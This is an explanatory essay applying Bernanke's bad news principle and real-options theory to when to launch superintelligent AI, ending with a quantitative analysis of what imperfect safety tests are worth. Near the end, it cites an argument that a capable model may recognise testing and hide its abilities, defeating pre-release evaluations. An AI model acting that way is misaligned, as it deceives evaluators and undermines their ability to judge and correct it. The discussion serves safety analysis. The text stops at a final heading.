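# The bad news principle and the timing of a catastrophic transition

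## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Some choices cannot be reversed. A steel plant can make only steel, and a species does not return once its last habitat is gone. Since the 1970s, economists have worked out when to make such a choice if its results are uncertain and better information may arrive later. They developed the theory for factories, mineral leases and forests. In principle, it applies equally well to a society that can begin a technological transition now or later, cannot reverse it, and may find that it ends in catastrophe.

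The transition now under public debate is the launch of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. In an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote a plan for slowing its arrival, argued that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom leans against delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and concludes that, for the sake of people now alive, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Both consider the launch risky, but they disagree about when to take the risk.

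### A good bet that is still worth postponing

Suppose a buyer has found a house at a fair price and, based on what she knows today, expects to come out ahead by buying it. A surveyor's report on the foundations will arrive on Friday, and the seller will hold the house until then. The buyer should still wait, because the report may show that the house is sinking, and if she has already signed, it will be too late to back out.

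The economist Robert Pindyck illustrates the same reasoning with a numerical example in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990). A firm can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the expected revenue is worth $1,100 today.

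Business schools teach the net present value rule for such cases, which is to invest if the expected future cash flows, discounted to today, are worth at least what the project costs. The factory passes, with a net present value of $300. But suppose the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up. Half the time it then pays $800 for a factory worth $1,650, and half the time it builds nothing. The average profit is $425, which is worth $386 today, so the firm gains $86 by waiting.

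The $86 is the gain from waiting minus its cost. A firm that waits gives up its first $100 of revenue but saves about $73 by paying for the factory a year later, so waiting costs it about $27. The gain is that it never pays $800 for a factory that turns out to be worth $550. Avoiding that $250 loss, at even odds and a year from now, is worth about $114 today. (The rounded figures differ by $87.)

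Waiting is not always right. Pindyck notes that the net present value rule is correct if the firm must build today or never. If the factory costs less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the revenue lost by waiting a year outweighs the protection against bad news. It should also build at once at the factory's original price if the chance of good news is above 88 per cent.

### Optimal stopping

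The factory is a small case of what mathematicians call an optimal stopping problem. Someone watches a situation change and must choose the moment, if any, to take a single final action. In each period she compares the value of acting now with the value of keeping the choice open for one more period:

V(t) = max { A(t), E[V(t+1)] − c }

Here A(t) is the expected value of acting at time t given what she knows then, E[V(t+1)] is what she expects the choice to be worth next period, and c is the cost of waiting. If there is a last possible date, she can solve the problem backwards. On that date she can no longer wait, so she follows the net present value rule and acts if A is positive. This determines what the choice is worth on the last date, which she uses to decide what to do on the date before, and so on back to the present.

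In the standard model of a single all-or-nothing project, as described by Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003) in *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, the investor acts the first time the project's value crosses a critical threshold, which can be far above the cost. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) begins with the example of a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park. Because building the canal is irreversible but postponing it is not, McDonald and Siegel argue that the benefits should exceed the costs by some margin before construction starts. They found that, under quite ordinary assumptions, it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

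In Pindyck's version, the investor should wait until the project's value reaches its cost multiplied by β/(β − 1), where β depends on the interest rate, the yearly return that the investor gives up by waiting, and how much the project's value fluctuates. If the first two are both 4 per cent and the standard deviation of yearly changes in value is 20 per cent, β equals 2 and the threshold is twice the cost. With a standard deviation of 30 per cent, the threshold rises to about 2.8 times the cost.

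It may also be best never to make the irreversible choice. Maler and Fisher (2006), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, illustrate optimal stopping with the question of when, if ever, to cut down an old-growth forest that is also valuable if left standing.

### Information that could change the decision

The firm gains information by waiting a year. Economists define the value of information as the improvement a person can expect from deciding with it instead of without it. Information therefore has value only if it could change the decision. For example, a survey of a house's foundations has no value to a buyer who would take the house even if they were cracked.

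Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, observed that most theories of investment recognised only what an investor already knows and what he will find out after investing. Bernanke built his own theory on a third kind of information, which the investor does not yet have but can get by waiting. The investor can learn it without taking any step towards the commitment itself. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, states explicitly that delay gains nothing where nobody can resolve the ignorance.

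The firm is like the holder of a call option, a contract that gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. The owner buys if the share rises and lets the option lapse if it falls. Building the factory uses up the firm's option, and Pindyck counts that loss as part of the cost. The full cost is therefore $1,186 ($800 for the factory plus $386 for the option), which is more than the $1,100 the factory is worth.

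### Arrow, Fisher and Henry

The idea came into economics partly through work on conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied how a planner should treat a development that permanently destroys a natural site. Anthony Fisher later set out the model in its simplest form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). A planner can develop or preserve a tract of land in each of two periods, but land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. In the first period, nobody knows how the future benefits of preservation, P, will compare with those of development, D.

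A planner who preserves the land now can choose again in the second period between preservation, with benefit P, and development, with benefit D. If she replaces these unknown benefits with their averages and picks the larger, she values the second period at max{E[P], E[D]}. If she recognises that she will know P and D before she chooses again, she values it at E[max{P, D}]. The second value is never smaller, because choosing after learning the benefits is at least as good as choosing before. Only preservation brings the difference between the two values, so that difference is an extra cost of developing now.

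Arrow and Fisher called the value of waiting before an irreversible choice "quasi-option value", to distinguish it from an older "option value" based on risk aversion. Quasi-option value does not depend on risk aversion, so even a planner who cares only about average outcomes should take it into account.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, illustrated how much waiting can be worth with a partly invented example about a wild relative of corn from a remote mountain range in Mexico. The plant is perennial, and breeders might derive a cheaper crop from it. With their numbers, the expected future benefits were $3.1 billion from developing the land and less than $0.8 billion from preserving it. Preservation still had a quasi-option value of $0.33 billion, because the plant might turn out to be worth far more than expected. The planner should therefore develop at once only if the immediate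 benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.33 billion.

According to the OECD chapter, Bulte and colleagues (2002) studied Costa Rican forests and found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

Fisher argued in 1997 that quasi-option value and the investment theorists' option value are the same. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that they differ. Quasi-option value is the value that learning adds if one postpones. The investment theorists' option value is the net value that postponing adds over the best now-or-never choice. Under Traeger's definitions, Pindyck's factory has a quasi-option value of about $114 and an option value of about $86, and the difference is the cost of waiting.

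Fisher and Hanemann also assume that what the planner learns does not depend on whether she develops the land. This assumption suits plants, since botanists learn about a wild grass by studying it and would learn nothing from ploughing up its habitat, but it may suit technologies less well.

### When standing still is dangerous too

In the land problem nothing terrible happens while the planner waits, but in other problems waiting can do serious harm. The OECD chapter mentions climate policy, where postponing action avoids spending money that nobody could recover later but also allows warming to build up, perhaps irreversibly.

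Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks, terms that the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains. A state risk comes from being in a certain situation, and it accumulates with the time spent there. The chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, is greater over twenty years than over ten. A step risk comes from making a transition, and does not in general depend on how long the transition takes. If a transition would end a state risk, that is a reason to hurry, but a step risk alone gives no general reason to hurry or to hold back.

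Launching superintelligent AI carries a step risk, but if it succeeds it might end state risks that people face today, so those risks count against waiting. How heavily they count depends on whose losses are included. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. The instalment also lists the opposing consideration that people now alive are likely to die within a century and that advanced technology might save them. The surgery comparison in Bostrom's 2026 paper rests on this opposing consideration.

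### Learning about a risk and reducing it

Delay can be better than acting now only if the later decision will be better informed or the action itself will have become better, as the online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out. For example, a patient might put off an operation to have a scan, which shows her doctors how dangerous the operation is, or to get fitter, which makes it less dangerous.

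Arguments about AI often conflate learning about a risk with reducing it. Suppose that experts put the current risk of a launch, p0, at 20 per cent. They then spend a year studying the danger, which does not change in that time. Their updated estimate, p1, will be either 5 or 35 per cent, with equal odds. The average is still 20 per cent, as it must be if the first estimate made proper use of what they knew. The study does not make the launch any safer. It is useful only if one of the two results would stop them from launching, which requires 35 per cent to be above the threshold risk, the level at which the best alternative to launching becomes preferable.

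Now suppose the experts spend the year on safety engineering instead and reduce the risk from 20 to 15 per cent. That would prevent one catastrophe in every twenty such launches, even if it changed nobody's mind about whether to launch. Kokotajlo argues for delay mainly because it gives people time to solve problems in this way. Bernanke's theory covers a different reason to delay, in which an investor waits for news about a project whose prospects he cannot improve.

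Bernanke wanted to explain why business investment collapses in some years and booms in others. His 1980 paper described the motive for waiting as essentially caution, a concern that bad news might arrive, and an article of the same title, Bernanke (1983), published the theory from which the bad news principle takes its name. According to the principle, the gain from waiting before an irreversible commitment depends only on the unfavourable news that might arrive. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, stresses the odd consequence that it makes no difference how good the good news might be. For a launch that already looks worth the risk, this seems to mean that only the chance of finding evidence that safety is very hard can justify delay.

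## Bernanke's proof that only bad news counts

Suppose a project costs 100. It pays 20 at once and either 150 or 60 a year later, with equal odds. The investor can build now or wait until next year, when she will learn which payoff it will be. If she waits, she misses the 20 but can still receive the later payoff by building then. Assume the interest rate is zero.

If she invests now, she expects to earn 20 + 105 − 100 = 25. If she waits, she invests only after good news and earns 50 half the time, so waiting is also worth 25 and she is indifferent between the two.

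If the good payoff rises from 150 to 1,500, investing now is worth 20 + 780 − 100 = 700. Waiting is worth half of 1,400, which is also 700, so the investor is still indifferent. If instead the good payoff stays at 150 and the bad one falls from 60 to 40, investing now is worth only 15. Waiting is still worth 25, because an investor who waits never builds in the bad case, so she should wait.

A little algebra shows why the good payoff makes no difference. Let I be the cost of the project, y the immediate payoff, π the chance of good news, and G and B the good and bad payoffs, with B < I < G.

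Invest now: y + πG + (1 − π)B − I

Wait: π(G − I)

Difference: y − (1 − π)(I − B)

The term πG appears in both of the first two lines, so subtracting one line from the other cancels it. The investor receives G on the same date whether she builds early or late, so it does not favour either choice. The subtraction leaves y, the cost of waiting, and (1 − π)(I − B), the gain from waiting. The gain is the chance of bad news multiplied by the loss she avoids if it comes. In the original example, the cost and the gain are both 20. Lowering the bad payoff to 40 raises the gain to 30 and leaves the cost at 20.

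The chance of good news does matter, since it determines the chance of bad news. The good payoff must also be above 100, or she would not build when she hears of it. With a good payoff of 101, both choices are worth 0.5. The same is true of Pindyck's factory. If the good price were $1,500 instead of $150, the net present value of building at once would rise from $300 to $7,050, and waiting a year would still add $86. In *Investment under Uncertainty*, List and Haigh later tested the prediction on students and professional traders.

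### The general model

In his 1980 working paper, Bernanke proved the result for any finite number of periods. Maoz cites page 91 of Bernanke's 1983 article for the principle itself.

The model has one investor and one indivisible project, which is no longer available after a last date T. At each date the investor is in one of a finite number of information states, meaning that she knows certain things about the project, and she knows the odds of moving from each state to the next ones. R is the amount by which the project's long-run return exceeds that of a liquid asset, and Eₜ[R] is her estimate of it at date t. Building the project at date t costs kₜ, which never falls as time passes. The increase from one date to the next, cₜ = kₜ₊₁ − kₜ, is the cost of waiting. It stands for lost output, or for the extra expense of building in a hurry. (The immediate payoff of 20 in the example has the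 same effect as a building cost that rises from 80 to 100.)

Bernanke solves the problem backwards. On the last date the value of waiting, Q, is zero, and at every earlier date:

Qₜ = Eₜ[ max { Eₜ₊₁[R] − kₜ₊₁, Qₜ₊₁ } ]

Q is thus the average, over the states she might reach next period, of the better of building then and waiting again.

According to Bernanke's Proposition 1, she should commit if Eₜ[R] − kₜ is greater than Qₜ. Since she can always do nothing, Qₜ is never negative, and it is usually positive.

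Proposition 2 is the same condition in another form, and it contains the bad news principle. Subtract Eₜ[R] − kₜ₊₁, the profit she now expects from building next period, from both sides. On the left, only the cost of waiting remains. On the right, carry out the subtraction separately for each state she might reach. If she would build in that state, the larger of the two values is the profit from building, and subtracting that same profit leaves zero. Something is left over only in the states where she would hold back. Call the set of these states A. She should commit if:

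cₜ > Pr(A) × E[ Qₜ₊₁ − (Eₜ₊₁[R] − kₜ₊₁) | A ]

Bernanke stated this as a rule. An investor should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that next period's news will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. The size of the mistake is what she would then pay to get her option back. States in which she would be glad to have invested add zero to this product, however large her gain.

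Investing early can be a mistake in this sense even when the project is still expected to make a profit. For example, a project might cost 80 to build now, 90 next year and 100 the year after. Good and bad news are equally likely next year. After good news, the return is certain to be 200. After bad news, it is equally likely to be 160 or 40, and the investor learns which a year later. If she builds for 90 after bad news, her expected profit is 10. Waiting another year is worth 30, because she has an even chance of earning 60 and otherwise builds nothing. Having already built would therefore be a mistake of 20. Bad news has a probability of one half, so the expected gain from waiting today is 10. This equals the increase in the building cost from 80 to 90, so investing now and waiting are both worth 70.

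Now raise the 160 to 1,600. Investing now and waiting are both worth 430. Even a spectacular recovery after bad news has no effect on the choice, because an investor who had waited would build in time to enjoy it too. The same is true over any number of periods. Let Dₜ be the value of waiting minus the value of committing. The subtraction in Proposition 2 then gives:

Dₜ = Eₜ[ max { 0, Dₜ₊₁ } ] − cₜ, with D = k − R at the last date

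On the last date, D is negative whenever the return R exceeds the building cost. One step earlier, the formula replaces every negative D with zero, so the amount by which R exceeds the cost cannot affect any earlier decision.

### When prospects get better and waiting gets more attractive

Bernanke also wanted a way to compare two sets of prospects. He defined z as the net return from building, as the investor will see it next period, minus the value of waiting at that time. If z is positive, building today will turn out to have been right, and if z is negative, it will turn out to have been a mistake. If F(x) is the probability that z is no greater than x, the gain from waiting is the area under F to the left of zero:

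gain from waiting = ∫ F(x) dx, from −∞ to 0

A new distribution is a "negative spread" of the old one if, for values below zero, its F is nowhere lower and somewhere higher, meaning that mistakes have become more likely or larger. Proposition 3 follows from this definition. Suppose an investor is indifferent between building and waiting, and her prospects are replaced with a negative spread while the cost of waiting stays the same. Only the area under F to the left of zero enters the comparison, and that area has grown, so she must now prefer to wait.

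Bernanke drew three negative spreads. In one, very good and very bad news both become more likely, which is what people usually mean by greater uncertainty. In another, the project becomes less attractive on average. In the third, it becomes more attractive on average, but the investor still waits.

Bernanke had described this odd case a year earlier in his doctoral thesis, *Long-term Commitments, Dynamic Optimization, and the Business Cycle* (1979). He imagined an investor who decides that the good outcomes are much better than she thought and the bad ones a little worse. The expected value of the investment may rise, yet she reduces the amount she plans to invest. He explained the asymmetry in terms of regret. Someone who invested too little can correct the error as soon as the news arrives, whereas someone who invested too much regrets it permanently.

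Like quasi-option value, Bernanke's result does not depend on a dislike of risk. He pointed out that Proposition 3 holds even for people who enjoy risk.

Bernanke concluded that before the last date, a positive net present value is irrelevant to the timing of an irreversible commitment. He remarked that it is easy to construct cases in which an investor should start a project with a small positive present value now but delay one with an arbitrarily large present value. In one variant of the opening example, the later payoff is 101 or 80. Investing now is worth 10.5 and waiting only 0.5, so the investor should build. In another, the later payoff is 1,500 or 40. Investing now is worth 690 and waiting is worth 700, so she should wait.

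In the second variant, an impatient investor who builds at once gives up 10 out of 700. Raising the good payoff does not change the difference between building now and building later, but it makes that difference small compared with her expected payoff from either choice. The principle determines which date is better, but the better date may be worth little more than the other.

### News is not the same as uncertainty

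Bernanke noted that uncertainty affects the decision only if the investor can expect to reduce it soon. He used a version of the model in which the investor chooses how much to invest and can later increase that amount but never decrease it. This let him separate how good a project looks from how much there is left to learn about it.

Bernanke pictured the investor's beliefs as an urn of white and black marbles, in which the share of white marbles is her estimate of the chance of a favourable outcome. Each period she observes one outcome and adds a marble of the matching colour. The fewer marbles the urn holds, the more a new one can change the share. Bernanke proved that an investor with a nearly empty urn will invest less than one who has the same estimate and a full urn. In this version she invests until the cost of waiting equals the chance that her holding will prove too large, multiplied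 by what she would then pay to undo the last unit of it.

What counts as bad news also depends on the commitment. Bernanke's main example is a country that imports energy and faces a new cartel of exporters, which may collapse or last. Investors can buy energy-intensive machines, which are very productive if the cartel collapses but not if it survives, or energy-saving machines, whose output lies in between and does not depend on the cartel. Investors may leave their money idle even though it earns nothing and every machine earns something, because the cartel's collapse would be bad news for anyone who had bought energy-saving machines, and its survival would be bad news for anyone who had bought the others.

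Suppose that investors value next year's output at 90 per cent of this year's, and that the cartel has an even chance of surviving the next period. Bernanke's conditions then imply that nobody invests if an energy-using machine yields less than 82 per cent of what an energy-saving one does while the cartel lasts, and an energy-saving machine yields less than 82 per cent of what an energy-using one would without the cartel. He added a deliberately extreme case, in which investors are at first willing to invest everything they have. He then multiplied the yield of energy-using machines by a thousand if the cartel collapses and by ten if it survives, and the yield of energy-saving machines by a hundred in both cases. All the machines are now far more valuable, but investment will probably fall to zero, because choosing the wrong machine has become a much bigger mistake.

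### Maoz's ladder of profits

Bernanke's project has a last date. In the later literature on investment, an opportunity usually lasts forever and its value moves up and down without end. McDonald and Siegel, whose paper came out as an article in 1986, worked in that setting and found a formula for what the right to invest is worth. If V is the project's present value, I its cost and C the threshold at which the firm should invest, the right is worth

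(C − I) × (V/C)^β

where β is the same number as in Pindyck's rule. If β is 2, the right to invest in a project whose net present value today is exactly zero is still worth 25 cents for every dollar that the project costs.

McDonald and Siegel explained the value of waiting by saying that a firm that waits can still gain from favourable movements and is protected from unfavourable ones. A firm that has already invested also gains from favourable movements, so only the protection distinguishes the two. Their formula cannot show this because it uses the variance of the project's value, and a higher variance makes both large rises and large falls more likely.

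Maoz separated the two. In his model, a firm can pay a cost I to enter a business that it can never leave. Each year, its profit moves up or down one level. The profit at each level and the odds of moving up from it can be anything, as long as higher levels have higher profits.

Suppose the profit is now on rung i, and compare entering at once with waiting until it first reaches the next rung up. Let E be the expected discounted profit that the business earns before that moment, and let B now stand for the expected discount factor, which is what one dollar paid at that moment is worth today. (If the profit may never reach the next rung, B is lower.) The value of the business today is E plus B times its value on the next rung:

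V(i) = E + B × V(i+1)

The firm should enter now if V(i) − I is greater than B × [V(i+1) − I]. Put the first equation into this condition, and B × V(i+1) is on both sides. It cancels and leaves:

E > (1 − B) × I

The left side is the profits that the firm gives up by waiting, and the right side is what it saves by paying the entry cost later, or perhaps never. Both depend only on what happens before the profit rises above its present level. Maoz proved that the firm need not consider longer waits, because if entering now is better than waiting for the next rung, it is also better than waiting for any higher one.

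He then reinterpreted the condition by dividing both sides by 1 − B, so the firm should enter if E/(1 − B) is greater than I. The left-hand side is the value the business would have if its profit could never rise above today's level. In this truncated version, profit stays on rung i for another year whenever it would have climbed to rung i + 1, and otherwise moves as before. The firm should therefore enter as soon as the business would be worth more than its cost even with no chance of better news.

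Suppose the yearly profit is 10, and next year it will either rise or fall to 6 for good, with even odds. The interest rate is 10 per cent. Before any rise, the business earns 10 now plus an even chance of 6 a year from next year on, which together are worth 40 today. B is a half divided by 1.1, or about 0.45, so the truncated business is worth 40/0.55, or about 73. If entry costs 70, the firm should enter today, and if it costs 80, the firm should wait, whether the better profit is 11 or 1,000.

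Maoz used the result to correct a common description of the investment problem. Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal had described it in 1999 as a choice between a larger net benefit and an earlier one. Maoz replied that this is right only if the investment yields a single reward. When it yields a stream of profits, the larger later benefit is good news that the firm will enjoy whether it invests now or waits. The firm instead trades off the profit it could earn in the meantime against the advantage of paying later.

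He found the same trade-off in the "smooth pasting" condition, which economists use to find the best threshold when profits change continuously. The condition concerns two curves plotted against the current profit, one for the value of investing now and one for the value of waiting. The curves must meet at the threshold, which is called value matching. Smooth pasting also requires them to have the same slope there. Value matching holds for any threshold the firm might pick, because the firm invests on reaching it, so the slopes are needed to identify the best one. Economists had derived the condition rigorously but, according to Maoz, had not given it an economic meaning.

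On his ladder, the difference in slope is how much more one step up adds to the value of waiting than to the value of the business. He showed that this difference is positive exactly when E is greater than (1 − B) × I. Equal slopes therefore mean that the profit the firm would give up by waiting, E, equals what it would save by paying later, (1 − B) × I.

If a government caps profits at some level above the entry threshold, the business is worth less, but firms enter at the same profit as before. Maoz noted that competition has the same effect when the entry of rivals stops the price from rising further, a result that John Leahy had proved in 1993 with a longer proof. Panteghini and Scarpa (2001), in *Incentives to (Irreversible) Investments Under Different Regulatory Regimes*, compared a pure price cap with a rule that tightens the cap when a firm's profits pass a given level. The two rules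 have the same effect on investment because the second, a form of profit sharing, reduces the value of investing and the value of waiting by the same amount.

### The running minimum

In Maoz's model, profit moves one step at a time, but real news can arrive in jumps. Boyarchenko's *Irreversible Decisions and Record-Setting News Principles* (2004) extended the theory to prices that can jump and expressed the best time to act in terms of record low and record high prices. Boyarchenko and Levendorskiǐ's *Real Options and the Universal Bad News Principle* then extended the rule to a much wider range of payoffs.

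To apply their rule to an investment, the investor first converts its cost into a yearly charge. Spending I once is equivalent to paying interest on I forever, so each year's net payoff is the revenue minus that interest. For each possible future, the investor then replaces every year's net payoff with the running minimum, which is the lowest net payoff so far. For example, 5, 7, 3, 6, 2 becomes 5, 5, 3, 3, 2. The investor then discounts the new streams and averages them over all possible futures, and should commit the first time the result is zero or more.

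The rule resembles ordinary net present value, except that the investor ignores any future rise in revenue and treats every new low as permanent. It also explains the size of the usual thresholds. Boyarchenko and Levendorskiǐ object that the multiple in the standard formula is only the result of a computation and has no economic meaning of its own. In Pindyck's case where the threshold is twice the cost, their formula makes the running minimum of the revenue worth exactly half as much as the revenue itself. The revenue must therefore be worth twice the cost before its running minimum covers the cost.

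For the processes to which Boyarchenko and Levendorskiǐ apply it, this rule gives the same value as Maoz's, although it looks more pessimistic because his truncated profit can recover to today's level after a fall and a running minimum never recovers. The underlying random factor moves with the same odds at every date and from every level, so a sequence of movements is as likely as the same sequence in reverse. At any given future date, the truncated process's distance below its starting level therefore has the same probability distribution as the running minimum's.

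The rule holds in some cases where smooth pasting does not. If a project's value can jump over the threshold, the usual argument for equal slopes no longer works, and Boyarchenko and Levendorskiǐ note that smooth pasting can fail. Their derivation does not use it.

They also show that variance is a poor measure of bad news. In numerical examples, they compared firms whose prospects had the same mean and variance but differed in how much of the variance came from sudden jumps rather than continual fluctuation. Firms exposed to sudden drops had a lower threshold for investing than the standard model without jumps would give. Even a moderate amount of jumping could change thresholds by more than 10 per cent. Drops also had a larger effect than upward jumps on the decision to invest.

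For an owner deciding whether to abandon a business permanently, only good news counts, because an owner who has left cannot benefit if things improve. Maoz calls this a "good news principle" for exit. The owner should give up a stream of payoffs when even its running maximum has no positive value.

### What the proof assumes

The cancellation depends on five assumptions:

- commitment is final;
- waiting keeps the option open;
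- the cost of waiting does not depend on the news;
- the news arrives without anyone acting;
- the payoff does not depend on the date of launch.

The table changes the opening example to break one of these at a time. In the unchanged example, investing now is worth the same as waiting, whether the good payoff is 150 or 1,500.

| Change to the example | Invest now (good payoff 150) | Wait (150) | Invest now (1,500) | Wait (1,500) |
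|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 700 | 700 |
| After bad news, the investor can sell the project for 80 | 35 | 25 | 710 | 700 |
| While she waits, she has a one in ten chance of losing the opportunity | 25 | 22.5 | 700 | 630 |
| After good news, the building cost rises by a tenth of the good payoff | 25 | 17.5 | 700 | 625 |
| She learns nothing unless she builds | 25 | 5 | 700 | 680 |
| A project built a year later pays a tenth more | 25 | 32.5 | 700 | 775 |

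If the investor can sell after bad news, her mistake shrinks from 40 to 20 and she should build at once. The good payoff still cancels, since investing now is ahead by 10 in both cases. Bernanke did not think that second-hand markets weaken the assumption of irreversibility much. One owner can sell a machine to another, but the economy as a whole still has the machine, and its resale price falls when the bad news reaches everyone. He left partial reversibility, such as converting an oil-fired plant to coal, as an extension of the model. When a firm can pay to enter and pay to leave, Maoz expects only the profit levels between the two thresholds to matter, a pattern related to what other economists call the "Goldilocks principle".

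If the opportunity may disappear, the good payoff no longer cancels out of the comparison between investing now and waiting. A one in ten chance of losing the project reduces the waiting investor's expected gain by a tenth, which is 2.5 in one case and 70 in the other. McDonald and Siegel studied a project whose value may suddenly and permanently fall to zero while the firm waits. They found that a greater chance of this makes the firm invest sooner, just as a higher interest rate does.

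Bernanke assumed that building costs rise on a schedule that the investor knows in advance. But good news may set off a rush to build that drives costs up, and better news may set off a bigger rush. An investor who waits then pays more in the case where she wants to build. With this effect, investing now beats waiting in the table by 7.5 when the good payoff is 150 and by 75 when it is 1,500.

If she can learn only by building, waiting just loses her the immediate 20. She would face the same gamble next year with the same knowledge, so the possibility of bad news gives her no reason to wait. Bernanke mentioned this case in his conclusion, suggesting that uncertainty may become a reason to invest when investing itself produces knowledge.

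The proof also requires G to be the same whether the investor builds now or later. If a better design would make a project built next year pay a tenth more, she should wait, and the size of the good payoff matters again. Waiting is better by 7.5 when the good payoff is 150 and by 75 when it is 1,500. If delay made the project worse instead, a larger good payoff would be a stronger reason to build now.

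## What the principle says about a catastrophic transition

Bernanke wrote about factories and machines, but with the symbols changed, his condition also applies to a launch. Suppose a successful transition is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0. If the current risk of catastrophe is p0, launching now is worth 1 − p0 on average. The fallback, the best a society can do without launching, is worth q. Launching is better than the fallback as long as the risk is below the threshold, p* = 1 − q. For example, if the fallback is worth 0.6, the threshold is 40 per cent.

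Suppose the society can also wait one period for news. It loses c by waiting, whatever it decides afterwards, just as the investor who waited always missed the immediate payoff of 20. The society then learns the updated risk, p1, and chooses between launching and the fallback.

Launch now: 1 − p0

Wait: E[ max{1 − p1, q} ] − c

If p1 is below p*, the society launches, which is worth 1 − p1. If p1 is above p*, it takes the fallback, which is then worth p1 − p* more than launching. Since the average of p1 is p0, the term 1 − p0 is part of both values and cancels. Waiting is better than launching now if:

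E[ max{p1 − p*, 0} ] > c

This is the bad news principle for a launch that already looks worth the risk (p0 is below p*). The left side is the gain from waiting. It equals the chance that news will push the risk above the threshold, multiplied by how far above the threshold the risk will then be on average. The experts' year of study will change their estimate from 20 per cent to either 5 or 35 per cent. If the threshold is 30 per cent, they gain 0.025 by waiting, because there is a one-half chance of exceeding the threshold by 0.05. If it is 40 per cent, they gain nothing, because neither estimate exceeds it.

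Uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to wait. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) applies real options theory, an investment theory that grew out of work like Bernanke's, to the race for artificial general intelligence. The standard theory predicts that extreme uncertainty about a technology delays investment. Tan asks why the United States and China are instead accelerating their investment while acknowledging that the technology could fail catastrophically, and answers that each is trying to pre-empt the other.

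But even a society with no rivals can face wide uncertainty and have no reason to wait. Suppose the current risk is 10 per cent and the threshold is 40 per cent. If a year of research will show the risk to be either 0 or 20 per cent, the society gains nothing by waiting, because both figures are below the threshold. Now suppose the research will probably lower the estimate to 8 per cent but has one chance in 21 of raising it to 50. The estimate varies slightly less than before (its standard deviation is 9 percentage points instead of 10), yet waiting gains about 0.005.

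### How much a safety test is worth

A current risk of 10 per cent is at the low end of some well-known estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent in 2023, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who put it at 10 to 25 per cent. It also cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These estimates concern AI in general, so they are only a rough guide to the risk of any particular launch.

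Suppose a society faces 100 launches, each with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and a fallback worth 0.6. Ten of them would end in catastrophe. A perfect test identifies those ten and raises no false alarms. The society takes the fallback in those cases and gets 0.6 instead of nothing, so the average gain over all 100 launches is 0.06.

Waiting for the results of any other test or research programme can gain at most p0 × q. At best, the news replaces a catastrophe, worth 0, with the fallback, worth q, and the catastrophe would otherwise happen with probability p0.

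Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test raises the alarm for 80 per cent of unsafe launches and 10 per cent of safe ones. Among the 100 launches, it produces eight correct alarms and nine false ones. After an alarm, the risk is therefore 8 in 17, or 47 per cent, which is above the threshold, so the society takes the fallback. It gains 0.6 in each of the eight unsafe cases and loses 0.4 in each of the nine safe ones, where it gives up a success. The total gain is 4.8 − 3.6 = 1.2, or 0.012 per launch, which is only a fifth of what the perfect test is worth.

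Another test detects 70 per cent of unsafe launches and raises false alarms for 15 per cent of safe ones. On average, it produces 7 correct alarms and 13.5 false ones per 100 launches, so a launch that triggers an alarm has a 34 per cent chance of being unsafe. That is below the threshold, so the society would launch anyway and the test is worth nothing. A society that obeyed the alarms would lose 0.012 per launch compared with having no test.

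The two tests look similar, but their alarms differ a lot in how strongly they point to danger. If d is the share of unsafe launches that a test detects and f is the share of safe launches for which it raises a false alarm, an alarm should stop the launch only if:

d / f > (1 − p0)(1 − q) / (p0 × q)

With a risk of 10 per cent and a fallback of 0.6, the right side is 6. An alarm must therefore be more than six times as likely for an unsafe launch as for a safe one. With the first test, an alarm is eight times as likely, and with the second, less than five times.

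Reassuring results do not add to any of these gains. Of the 100 launches, 83 pass the first test, and their remaining risk is 2.4 per cent. If a further inspection could certify half of them as completely safe, leaving the other half with a risk of 4.8 per cent, the society would still launch in all 83 cases, so the gain would still be 0.012.

Whether 0.012 justifies a year's delay depends on the value of c. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, puts the death rate at about 60 million a year out of 8 billion people, or 0.75 per cent. If only people now alive count, and a successful launch would have prevented all those deaths, c is about 0.0075. The first test would then be worth a wait of one year but not two, and even a perfect test would not be worth a wait of more than eight years.

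*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), by the mathematician Olle Häggström, argues that the tests leading companies run before releasing a model are fundamentally inadequate, because no finite number of tests can cover everything the model will encounter in use, and a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Such deception would lower the detection rate. If the false alarm rate stays at 10 per cent, a test becomes worthless once it detects only 60 per cent of unsafe launches.

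### Good and bad news come together

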